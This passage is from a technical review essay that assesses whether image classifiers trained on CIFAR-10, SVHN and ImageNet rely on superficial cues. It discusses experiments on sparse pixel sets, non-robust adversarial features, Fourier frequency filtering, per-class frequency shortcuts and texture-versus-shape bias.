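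The same work reports a higher score of 93.8% on CIFAR-10 for a network with a filter that favours high frequencies. A network without the filter scored 96.3%. The 93.8% is easy to misread because the filter removed only 63 of the 1,024 frequency components, keeping a 31 by 31 block out of 32 by 32, so the network still received many coarse patterns.

### Pictures with 95% of their pixels missing

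Carter and colleagues started with trained networks and looked for the fewest pixels that each one needed to keep its answer. Let *f*_*c*(*x*) be the network's confidence that image *x* belongs to class *c*, and let *x*_*S* be the same image with every pixel outside the set *S* masked. The set is sufficient if

*f*_*c*(*x*_*S*) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold such as 99%. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, far too many to try every possible set. The researchers therefore removed pixels one at a time:

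1. Start with the whole picture and note the network's answer.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, by giving it the average colour of the dataset, and measure the network's confidence in its original answer.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss does the least damage.
4. Repeat until every pixel is masked, then restore pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

This finds a small set, though not always the smallest. For ImageNet, it would have taken about four billion runs of the network per picture, so the researchers used a faster version that estimates the importance of all the pixels at once and masks them 100 at a time.

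On CIFAR-10, the sufficient sets for 99% confidence contained 22 to 26 pixels on average, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the sets for 90% confidence covered about 9% of the image on average. In one photograph of a pizza, the pixels in the set came mainly from the edge of the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network classifies an image with high confidence from pixels that make no sense to people.

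A network's confidence in such small sets of pixels could be a quirk of that network rather than a result of patterns in the dataset. To check, the researchers trained new networks from scratch on these pixels alone, using the correct labels. In every training and test image, they kept the pixels that the search had removed last, 5% of the image for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet, and set the rest to zero. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

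| Network and dataset | Whole images | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

With the selected pixels, the networks lost at most 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, one network lost 6 points and the other lost 10, though Carter and colleagues also describe this loss as small.

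Four people then classified 100 CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to the selected 5% of pixels. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. People's accuracy on whole CIFAR-10 pictures is about 94%.

This comparison favours the new networks, because they had learned from 50,000 sparse pictures and the people had seen none. A fairer comparison is with networks that had learned from whole pictures and were then given pixels selected by a different network. Three such networks scored between 25.8% and 29.2%, not far above the people's 19.2%. Most of the difference between 19% and 95% therefore seems to come from practice with sparse pictures, or from how the pixels were selected, rather than from a general difference between human and machine vision.

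### Whether the selection gives away the answer

The selecting network receives the whole picture and keeps the pixels that best support its classification, so the positions of those pixels could reveal the classification. Suppose it tended to keep pixels along the bottom edge of pictures it classified as ships and along the left edge of those it classified as trucks. A new network could learn to use these positions and score well even if the colours of the kept pixels contained no useful information.

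As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels to support the class that the network predicted, not the true class, so the selection couldn't correct the network's mistakes. But if the network is right about 95% of the time, the selection can still reveal the true class about 95% of the time.

Their results suggest that something like this happened. A ResNet20 trained on the pixels that ResNet18 had selected scored 94.9%, up from 92.5% on whole pictures. A ResNet18 trained on the pixels that ResNet20 had selected scored 92.5%, down from 95.2% on whole pictures. Both times, the new network's accuracy was close to what the network that had selected the pixels scored on whole pictures.

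The effect is larger on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur and other damage. ResNet20 scored 69.4% on the whole damaged pictures but 75.1% on the 5% of each picture that ResNet18 selected, the same as ResNet18's own score on the whole damaged pictures. It's hard to see how 5% of a picture could be more useful than all of it unless the selection added information.

Carter and colleagues instead take the exchange between networks as evidence that the selected pixels carry a valid signal whichever network finds them. That would explain why a second network can learn from the pixels, but not why it does better on them than on whole pictures. A direct test would be to paint all the selected pixels the same colour, so that only their positions could reveal the class.

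Random pixels do not have this problem, because no network chooses them. On CIFAR-10, 51 random pixels were enough for 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times chance. The random-pixel results for ImageNet are higher, but 10% of a 299 by 299 image is almost 9,000 pixels, about as many as in a complete 94 by 94 image. Spread over the whole image, they could well show an object's shape. The test with people covered only CIFAR-10, so it provides no evidence that people would fail on these ImageNet images.

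### Training on altered images with wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used test images that nobody had altered or selected. They suspected that adversarial changes work by manipulating patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs.

They define these patterns for a task with two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any number calculated from an image, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

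E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min_δ *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose one feature has an average correlation of 0.8, and an attacker can lower that to 0.5. The feature still points to the right class under attack. Another feature has an average correlation of 0.4, which an attacker can lower to −0.6. This feature helps with ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack.

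Ilyas and colleagues then built a training set in which only the non-robust features would be useful for the real task:

1. They trained an ordinary network on normal images.
2. For each training image *x*, they picked a target class *t*, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "truck" for every ship.
3. They searched for a slightly altered image *x*′ that the network would assign to the target class, by minimising the network's error *L*(*x*′, *t*) subject to ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.
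4. They replaced the correct label with the target. To a person, the result was an ordinary picture of a ship with the label "truck".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and labels.
6. They tested the new network on the ordinary test images with the correct labels.

The new network classified many test images correctly, which it should not have been able to do if the small changes were meaningless. On CIFAR-10, its test accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. On Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the corresponding figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

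The fixed rule gives stronger evidence than random targets, even though its test accuracy is lower. With random targets, the visible content of a picture is almost unrelated to its label, but a change towards "truck" may add faint traces of the features that people use to recognise trucks. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. With a fixed rule that always changes the class, a network that learned to rely on the visible content would call ordinary ships "truck" and get every test image wrong.

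A trained network designed the changes, so the training images contain information from that network, much as the selected pixels did in the experiment by Carter and colleagues. But the test images are ordinary photographs, so the new network could score well only if patterns like those in the changes also occur in such photographs and predict their class. Networks of five designs learned from such changes, some better than others.

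Not every adversarial example exploits a predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such cases separately as "adversarial bugs". These exceptions matter for explaining adversarial examples, but the second step of Jo and Bengio's argument requires only that enough predictive patterns exist.

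Robust features can also produce good test accuracy. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to resist adversarial changes, then built new training images designed to preserve only the features that this network used. A second network, trained on these images in the ordinary way, had good accuracy on the normal test set and kept much of it under adversarial attack. CIFAR-10 therefore contains at least two kinds of information that can raise a network's accuracy far above chance.

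### The objection that predictive features are real

Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion is less critical of networks than Jo and Bengio's. They argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Training rewards accuracy, so a network that uses every predictive pattern is doing what its designers trained it to do. On this view, adversarial examples look like errors only because people chose which changes to an image count as small.

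The objection is right that the patterns aren't accidents of the training sample. They also predict the labels of new images from the same source, so a network that uses them has learned something true about that source. It is wrong to say that such a network has memorised its training set or was lucky on the test. Carter and colleagues likewise call their pixel sets valid statistical patterns, although they regard a network's use of them as a pathology.

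But the blue-edge rule relies on a real regularity in where people photograph ships, which isn't part of what makes something a ship. If all equally predictive features are equally good for training, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then a high test score can't show that the network learned the ones that define the class. Their objection therefore supports the modest claim.

The network trained with the fixed rule illustrates this. Every picture in its training set that looked like a ship to a person had the wrong label, so the network did not learn to connect a ship's visible features with the label "ship". It still labelled 43.7% of the ordinary test pictures correctly.

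The experiment doesn't show that these patterns are superficial, however. Some might come from the fine structure of a cat's fur, which could be characteristic of cats even if it is too faint for people to notice. Such a pattern would be superficial under the recognition criterion but not under the definition criterion. Other patterns might come from cameras or compression. Ilyas and colleagues identify the patterns by how easily small changes reverse them, which doesn't reveal where they come from.

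### How much of a high score the cues could explain

The CIFAR-10 test accuracies that don't depend on selected test pixels are well below the usual 95%. They are up to 54% with random pixels and 63.3% with images that have random wrong labels.

Shared cues could support higher test accuracy than these results show, because the networks learned under poor conditions. Those in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, for example, had to find the useful patterns in pictures whose main content was irrelevant or misleading. Each experiment also isolated one kind of information, while a network trained on whole images can combine many kinds.

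Combining weak cues can make a large difference. Suppose that three rules for telling ships from trucks are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among them is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

and a vote among eleven such rules is right 98.8% of the time. Real cues are not independent. Water and a low horizon, for instance, will often mislead a classifier on the same picture, so the gain would be smaller. BagNets give some idea of what is possible, because they reach 87.6% by adding up evidence from patches that each cover about 2% of the picture.

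All the retrained networks in these experiments were convolutional, and most of the results date from 2019 and 2020. This matters less here than it would for a claim about what current networks have learned, because if any network can reach a certain accuracy from a given kind of information, that information is in the dataset.

The experiments that come closest to normal accuracy are the least convincing tests of the second step. BagNets can use features that people use, such as beaks and eyes, and the pixels selected by Carter and colleagues may encode the prediction of the network that selected them. The fixed-rule experiment does the most to rule out such features, but its network scored 52 percentage points below normal on CIFAR-10 and 32 points below on Restricted ImageNet. With random targets, the shortfall on Restricted ImageNet was only 9 points.

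Networks can therefore classify real photographs with accuracy far above chance using information that people do not use, and in one case this information was enough for most of the normal accuracy. None of these experiments shows that cues clearly outside the concept are enough for full accuracy. The remaining accuracy could come from learning the concept, but anyone who claims this would still have to show that it does not come from a combination of cues that no single experiment has isolated.

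## Filtering out frequencies: whether networks depend on image statistics

The experiments with patches, sparse pixels and wrong labels measured how accurate networks can become when they learn from limited information. They do not show what a network uses when it learns from whole pictures. To find out, researchers can remove something from the test pictures and measure how much accuracy a trained network loses. Jo and Bengio did this by removing spatial frequencies.

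### The radial mask and the random mask

Their filters apply the Fourier transform to a picture *X*, multiply each striped pattern in it by 1 or 0 according to a mask *M*, and reverse the transform:

*X*′ = *F*⁻¹(*F*(*X*) ∘ *M*),

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A pattern with a 1 in the mask stays exactly as it was, and a pattern with a 0 disappears.

The radial mask keeps the low frequencies. If the coarsest patterns are at the centre of the mask, then

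*M*[*i*, *j*] = 1 if the distance from (*i*, *j*) to the centre is at most *r*, and 0 otherwise.

Jo and Bengio chose a mask radius of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN. Images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels, so each colour channel has 1,024 frequency components. Counting the grid points inside each circle shows that the CIFAR-10 mask keeps 377 components (37%) and the SVHN mask keeps 61 (6%). The filtered images look blurred, but they lose a smaller share of their energy than of their components. If power falls with the square of frequency, the CIFAR-10 mask keeps about log 11 / log 16, or 86%, of the energy between 1 and 16 cycles per image.

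The random mask deletes each component with a probability of 0.1, regardless of its frequency. Jo and Bengio drew this mask once and applied it to every picture in the dataset, for both training and testing. It differs between the red, green and blue channels, so it can distort colours. They adjusted both filters so that objects remained easy to recognise in the filtered pictures. They left out MNIST because its handwritten digits were hard to recognise after filtering.

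### Every training set against every test set

Jo and Bengio used residual networks with 92 and 200 layers. In a residual network, each group of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks easier to train. For each dataset and depth, they trained one network on each version of the pictures (unfiltered, radially filtered and randomly filtered) and a fourth on all three versions together. They tested every network on all three versions of the test set.

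These are the error rates of the 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the shift gap.

| Training pictures | Unfiltered test | Radial test | Random test | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 points |
| Radial | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 points |
| Random | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% | 28.29 points |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% | 1.88 points |

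Each of the first three networks did well on the test set that matched its training set, with an error between 5.22% and 7.07%. Its generalisation gap could not have been larger than that error, since training accuracy cannot exceed 100%. An ordinary held-out test would therefore not have shown that one of them would mislabel a third of the pictures after a change of filter.

The 28-point gap in Jo and Bengio's summary is for the network trained on randomly filtered pictures, which nobody would use in practice. The gap is 18 points for the network trained on ordinary photographs.

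The effect is also lopsided, in that removing frequencies that were in the training pictures did far more damage than adding frequencies that were not. The network trained on radially filtered pictures, which contain no high frequencies, did slightly better on unfiltered pictures than on radially filtered ones. It did badly on randomly filtered pictures, probably because the random mask also deletes some of the low frequencies, which were all it had learned from.

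More than doubling the depth, from 92 layers to 200, made little difference. The shift gap went from 20.21 to 18.15 points for the network trained on unfiltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 28.27 to 28.29 points for the one trained on randomly filtered pictures.

The SVHN results followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The 200-layer network trained on unfiltered digits had an error of 1.88% on unfiltered digits, 8.31% on radially filtered ones and 2.42% on randomly filtered ones. Its shift gap was 6.43 points, almost the same as with 92 layers (6.46). The network trained on randomly filtered digits again had the largest gap, 7.89 points at both depths.

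### How much of the loss is missing information

A filter could lower accuracy by deleting information that any classifier would need. Jo and Bengio's results for networks trained on the filtered pictures allow an estimate of this effect. On CIFAR-10, the network trained and tested on radial pictures had an error of 7.07%, only 1.85 points more than the 5.22% of the network trained and tested on unfiltered ones, so the radial pictures still contain enough information for 93% accuracy. When the network trained on unfiltered pictures was tested on radial ones, its error rose by 18.15 points. Lost information accounts for only about 1.85 of those points, and the other 16.3 come from the way this network classifies.

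The same calculation gives a less striking result for SVHN. The matching network had an error of 4.90% on radial digits, 3.02 points more than the best result on unfiltered digits. Lost information therefore explains almost half of the ordinary network's 6.43-point gap. This makes sense, since the SVHN mask deletes 94% of the frequency components, compared with 63% for the CIFAR-10 mask.

### Dependence on fine detail and on superficial cues

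The radial mask leaves the low frequencies unchanged, so a network that used only those frequencies would give the same answer for a picture before and after filtering. Since the ordinary network changed many of its answers, it must have been using the high frequencies, or at least have been sensitive to their absence.

A network can lose accuracy on filtered images without having relied on superficial cues. For example, a network that located a ship's hull by its sharp outline could fail when the filter blurred that outline. It would not be robust, but it would have relied on a feature of the ship. Jo and Bengio infer reliance on surface statistics from the fall in accuracy. This inference needs evidence that the deleted frequencies carried something other than the object's own features. The filter cannot provide that evidence, because it deletes surface statistics and object features together.

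The experiment can also miss superficial cues, because it detects dependence on fine detail but not on coarse patterns. The blue-edge rule for ships and trucks depends on a large patch of colour at the bottom of the picture, a low-frequency pattern that the radial mask leaves almost unchanged. A classifier that followed this rule would have practically no shift gap between the unfiltered and radial tests, even though its cue is superficial.

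The remaining accuracy also matters for the strong claim that networks learn surface statistics instead of concepts. The ordinary network still classified 77% of the radial pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. If it had used only the deleted frequencies, its accuracy would have fallen to about chance, so it evidently depended on them only in part. The 77% does not establish that the rest of its knowledge was about objects, because low frequencies also contain superficial cues.

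### The same filter on other networks

Jo and Bengio trained each network with a single random seed and drew a single random mask, so chance could have affected their figures. But 18 points is far more than the variation between seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found, even on pixelated photographs. The random-mask result is less certain, because another draw might delete stronger or weaker patterns.

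Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) independently support the radial result in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images and tested them with radial masks of three sizes. A mask of radius 7 keeps 149 of the 1,024 frequency components, and one of radius 5 keeps 81. The table gives the networks' accuracies.

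| Network | Unfiltered | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 89.9% | 76.1% | 30.2% | 24.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.6% | 74.5% | 27.6% | 18.3% |
| DenseNet | 94.0% | 69.6% | 19.3% | 16.4% |
| ResNet50 with a penalty on high frequencies | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |

At radius 11, the four ordinary networks lost between 14 and 24 points, so Jo and Bengio's 18-point loss is typical. At radius 7, a stronger filter, the networks were not far above chance, so their dependence on fine detail, which had looked partial at radius 11, was nearly total.

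The last row shows that this collapse was avoidable. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained that network on unfiltered pictures only, but changed what training rewarded. They calculated how strongly a small change at each frequency would affect the network's error, and worked out *P*_*k*, the share of this sensitivity at *k* cycles per image. Training then minimised

error + λ · Σ *P*_*k*, summed over all *k* above *N*/6,

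where *N* is the width of the picture in pixels and λ, set to 0.5, controls the strength of the penalty. For CIFAR-10, the penalty applies to frequencies above about five cycles.

With this penalty, the network lost less than one point of accuracy at radius 11. At radius 5, its accuracy was still 78.3%, so those 81 components contain far more usable information than the ordinary networks drew from them. The penalty lowered accuracy on unfiltered pictures by 7.8 points. Fine detail in CIFAR-10 therefore helps a network get the highest test score, and a researcher who chose between the two networks by that score would pick the one that fails under the filter.

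The same measure of sensitivity helps to explain why SVHN networks were less affected by a much harsher mask. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive to high frequencies, while SVHN networks are most sensitive to low ones. ImageNet networks respond to a wide range, with a peak in the middle. On 224-pixel-wide images from 25 ImageNet classes, a radial mask of radius 37 reduced a ResNet50's accuracy from 84.6% to 77.2%. How much a network depends on fine detail therefore varies with its training images, so figures for CIFAR-10 do not apply to image classifiers in general.

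### How people cope with filtered pictures

Jo and Bengio's interpretation assumes that the filters barely affect people, but their only evidence for this is example pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) measured people's accuracy on twelve kinds of altered photographs in 82,880 laboratory trials, and compared it with that of three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories such as "dog", "car" or "chair".

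People were more accurate than the networks on blurred photographs, by one of the larger margins in the study. This supports the assumption that removing high frequencies harms networks more than people. However, the photographs were larger than CIFAR-10 images and the blur was gradual, so the study does not show how many points to subtract from Jo and Bengio's gap to account for human errors.

Another of the twelve alterations tested the role of surface statistics more directly. It equalised the photographs' power spectra, so that the distribution of energy across frequencies could no longer distinguish the classes. People did only slightly better than the networks on these images. If the networks had classified mainly by this distribution, the alteration should have hurt them far more than it hurt people. The result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis for these three networks,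 but it does not rule out a reliance on other surface statistics.

People may cope well with blur because they use little fine detail even in sharp pictures. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, point out that the eye's optics and early visual processing remove much of the high-frequency information when a picture appears only briefly. They blurred the test photographs for a large image-text model of the CLIP type and compared its mistakes with those of people who had seen the photographs without blur. Their measure, error consistency, is 0 if two observers err on the same pictures no more often than expected by chance, and 1 if they always err on the same pictures. Moderate blurring raised the model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37.

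If people can still recognise filtered images because they never used the detail that the filter removes, their success reflects their eyesight rather than their concepts. This objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, whose images contain at most 16 cycles across their width. People can easily see patterns that coarse when an image fills part of a screen. The objection is stronger for ImageNet, where the finest patterns may be too small to see at a glance.

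### Training on several filters at once

Training on all three versions together reduced the shift gap on CIFAR-10 to 1.88 points. It could hardly have fallen further, since the network's error on radial pictures was 7.25%, close to the 7.07% of a network trained only on those pictures. On SVHN, the gap was still 2.93 points, but the network's error on radial digits was no higher than that of a network trained only on them. The remaining gaps were almost entirely due to information missing from the radial images.

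Jo and Bengio thought that the network had merely become used to varying statistics. They compared this with training on adversarial examples, which protects a network from some attacks but not others. A more favourable reading is that the network learned to use the objects, because a rule that works on all three versions has to use something they share, and they were designed to show the same objects. On that reading, the first networks failed because their training pictures were too uniform.

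The two readings lead to different predictions about an alteration that was absent from training. A network that has learned to recognise the objects should cope with it, but one that has only become used to particular filters should fail again. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* tested this with Jo and Bengio's filters and MNIST, training networks on two versions of the digits and testing them on the third. In a harder variant, the training digits from 0 to 4 had one filter and those from 5 to 9 had the other, so a network could use the filter as a shortcut to tell which half of the digits a picture belonged to. The paper's own method, which removes texture information from a network's answers, had a clear advantage in the hardest case, where the training filters were tied to the digits and the random filter was kept for the test.

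Geirhos and colleagues ran the more extensive test, using photographs and a wider range of alterations. They trained 50-layer residual networks from scratch on the 16 categories. A network trained on one kind of distortion consistently outperformed people on that kind, often by a large margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount.

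They also trained networks on eight kinds of image at once, leaving out only one of the two kinds of noise. These networks reached high accuracy on all eight kinds but scored 11% to 14% on the noise they had not seen. Guessing would score 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

This is what Jo and Bengio's reading predicts. Learning to handle eight kinds of image did not give the networks a general ability to find the object in a damaged picture. Eight kinds may still be too few, and a much greater variety might produce that ability. People have far more varied visual experience, although, as Geirhos and colleagues note, they had never seen many of the exact alterations in the experiment.

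The network with a penalty on high frequencies resisted the radial filter without having trained on filtered pictures, so familiarity with them can't explain its robustness. The penalty targeted the frequencies that the filter deletes, but changing the frequencies a network uses can also affect how it responds to other alterations. On the subset of ImageNet, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a stronger version of the penalty helped with some other kinds of damage. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 54.2% on pictures with artificial snow, though only from 44.6% to 46.7% with artificial fog. When the researchers cut each CIFAR-10 picture into four squares and shuffled them, the penalised network lost more accuracy than the ordinary one, scoring 43.2% against 66.5%. This suggests that it depended more on the overall layout of the picture.

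The networks of 2018 are also a poor guide to current ones. Wolff and colleagues note that recent models outperform people on some kinds of image damage. Neural networks therefore do not necessarily do worse than people on distorted pictures. This does not settle which interpretation is right, because very large training sets collected from the web could well include pictures with similar damage.

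### Small sets of frequencies that suffice for a class

Jo and Bengio's masks are the same for every class, so they cannot show whether a network recognises zebras and ships by different frequencies. Wang and colleagues investigated this in 2023 with a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each class, their method works as follows:

1. Delete one frequency from the pictures of that class and measure how much the network's error increases.
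2. Repeat this for every frequency, and rank the frequencies by the increase.
3. Keep only the top 5%, and delete all other frequencies from the test pictures of all ten classes.
4. Count how many pictures of the class the network still recognises, and how many pictures of other classes it now assigns to it.

The last count matters because a filter can push the network towards the same answer for every picture. Wang and colleagues say a network has a frequency shortcut for a class when both counts are high. The table gives some of their results for ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network.

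| Class | Recognised in full pictures | Recognised from 5% of frequencies | Other pictures assigned to the class after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| Humming bird | 94% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Trailer truck | 96% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The results differ greatly between classes. By this method, the network needed only a few frequencies to recognise a zebra, but it could not recognise any wagons from the frequencies that ranked highest for wagons. A single shift gap for a whole dataset averages over these differences.

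Altering the training pictures removed some shortcuts and created others. When the network was shown only 5% of a picture's frequencies, AutoAugment, a common technique that combines changes such as rotation and altered colour, reduced the share of zebras it recognised to 26%. Another technique, AugMix, reduced that share to 16% but raised the share of container ships recognised from 54% to 88%. Training on pictures with swapped textures left almost no shortcut for zebras, but the network recognised 98% of Siamese cats from their top frequencies and labelled over half of the other filtered pictures as Siamese cats. This fits Jo and Bengio's suspicion that varied training can close one gap and open another.

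Deleting one frequency at a time does not reveal when two frequencies matter only in combination. It is also slow. Wang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it would take 354 days for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and replaced it with a search that takes about nine days. This search divides the spectrum into large blocks, tries many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and keeps the selections that let the network classify images of a given class best. It then repeats the process with smaller blocks inside the best selections. After six rounds, 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the frequencies remain.

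On the ten-class subset, ResNet18 recognised 88% of airliners and 90% of oxen with the sets found by the new search, compared with 8% and 2% with those found by the old method. A low figure from either method may therefore mean only that the search missed a better set.

The next table gives the number of classes in the full ImageNet for which each of four networks recognised more than a given share of the test pictures using about 5% of the frequencies. ViT-b is a vision transformer, and CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers.

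| Network | More than 10% recognised | More than 50% | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 classes | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 classes | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-b | 520 classes | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 classes | 142 | 3 |

Weak frequency shortcuts, which let a network beat the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, are common in both convolutional networks and transformers. Strong ones are rare. Even CCT, when shown only the sets of frequencies that the search found, recognised more than half of the pictures in only 142 of the 1,000 classes. These results give little support to the idea that ImageNet networks identify most objects by a handful of frequencies.

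The only class above 90% for ResNet18 was "window screen". The network recognised 33 of the 50 full test pictures (66%) but 47 of the filtered ones (94%). Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on these few frequencies for such classes, and that this reliance kept it from learning other features of the object.

A simpler explanation is possible. A picture with only 5% of its frequencies consists of a few overlapping sets of stripes, which can resemble a mesh whatever the original showed. The network might therefore classify many filtered pictures as "window screen", including those of other classes. The 2023 study counted such false alarms, but the 2025 measure counts only correct answers, so it cannot rule this out. Even without false alarms, the result would show only that these frequencies are enough for the classification, not that the network does not use the frame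 or the window in the full picture.

Five searches on CIFAR-10 with the same network found different sets of frequencies for aeroplanes, corresponding to stripes in different directions. If several sets are each enough for a class, the network does not depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the shortcut as a type of visual pattern rather than a fixed list of frequencies.

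### When frequency shortcuts help and when they hurt

Wang and colleagues then tested whether networks do better or worse on new pictures of the classes with shortcuts. They used three main test sets:

- ImageNet-V2 consists of newly collected photographs of the same 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.
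- ImageNet-R consists of cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 of the classes.

The networks generally did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes in ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C, but worse in ImageNet-R. The researchers attribute the difference to texture, which the first two datasets largely preserve but the drawings and toys in ImageNet-R often lack. In line with this, the small sets of frequencies were much less useful for recognising images in ImageNet-R.

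The good results on the first two sets are weaker evidence of a benefit than they appear. Classes with shortcuts were also easier on the ordinary ImageNet test, so they may have stayed easier on new or damaged photographs for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. The reversal on ImageNet-R is harder to explain this way, because the easier classes became the harder ones. However, the comparison is still between different classes, and classes whose members all share a texture may be harder for any network to recognise in drawings.

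Wang and colleagues had warned in 2023 that shortcuts could create an illusion of generalisation when a new test set happens to contain the same patterns. They tested their networks on 700 pictures in styles such as painting and sketch, from ten classes that resembled the training classes. ResNet18 classified 43% of the fishing vessels as container ships, which the researchers counted as correct, compared with an average of 37% across the classes. They attribute the higher score to the similar texture of the two kinds of ship, but the difference is small, with only 70 pictures per class. They also expected tabby cats to benefit from the shortcut for Siamese cats, but the same network scored 27% on them, well below the average.

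A comparison of whole networks also shows that a network with more frequency shortcuts can be more robust than one with fewer. CCT could recognise many more classes from a few frequencies than ResNet50 could, but their accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same, at 80.57% and 80.1%. CCT scored slightly higher on ImageNet-V2, with 74.81% against 74.17%, and led by more on the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C, with 57.73% against 48.85%. Wang and colleagues suggest that CCT learned other features of the objects alongside the shortcuts. The two networks also differ in design and training, so their scores cannot show that the shortcuts themselves made CCT more robust.

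## Texture, shape and the arrangement of parts in networks trained on photographs

The networks that could recognise Siamese cats or window screens from a few frequencies seemed to respond to texture. A texture is a pattern with much the same statistics everywhere, such as fur, gravel or a wall of bottles. An object's shape is the set of contours that describe its form, including contours inside its outline.

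BagNets did well on ImageNet using only small image patches. This cast doubt on many researchers' assumption that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into wheels and windows, and these into cars. But BagNets cannot use an object's overall shape, so their success does not show what an ordinary network does when it can use both texture and shape.

### Photographs with one object's shape and another's texture

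To find out, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which the two cues disagree. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle.
2. They collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For manufactured things they were pictures crowded with many copies of the object.
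3. They kept only pictures that four well-known convolutional networks all classified correctly.
4. They combined an object picture with a texture picture by style transfer, an algorithm that changes the first picture until its texture statistics match those of the second, while roughly preserving its layout.

The image set contained five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, shape and texture came from the same category, so the cues conflicted in the other 1,200.

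Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks classified the same images. If *S* is the number of answers that name the shape's category and *T* the number that name the texture's category, then

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*).

People usually called a cat with elephant skin a cat, while most of the networks usually called it an elephant. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that name the shape's category, counting only answers that name the category of either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

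Geirhos and colleagues also ran simpler tests, in which networks did much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes and line drawings. These pictures look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks may have failed because the style was unfamiliar. That explanation is less likely for the conflict images, which look more like photographs. In a control experiment, another ten people had to ignore the shape and name the texture. They still gave many shape answers, so people seem to find shape hard to ignore.

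### Training on repainted photographs

The texture bias could come from the design of convolutional networks or from their training images. To separate these explanations, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which they replaced the texture of every image with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label.

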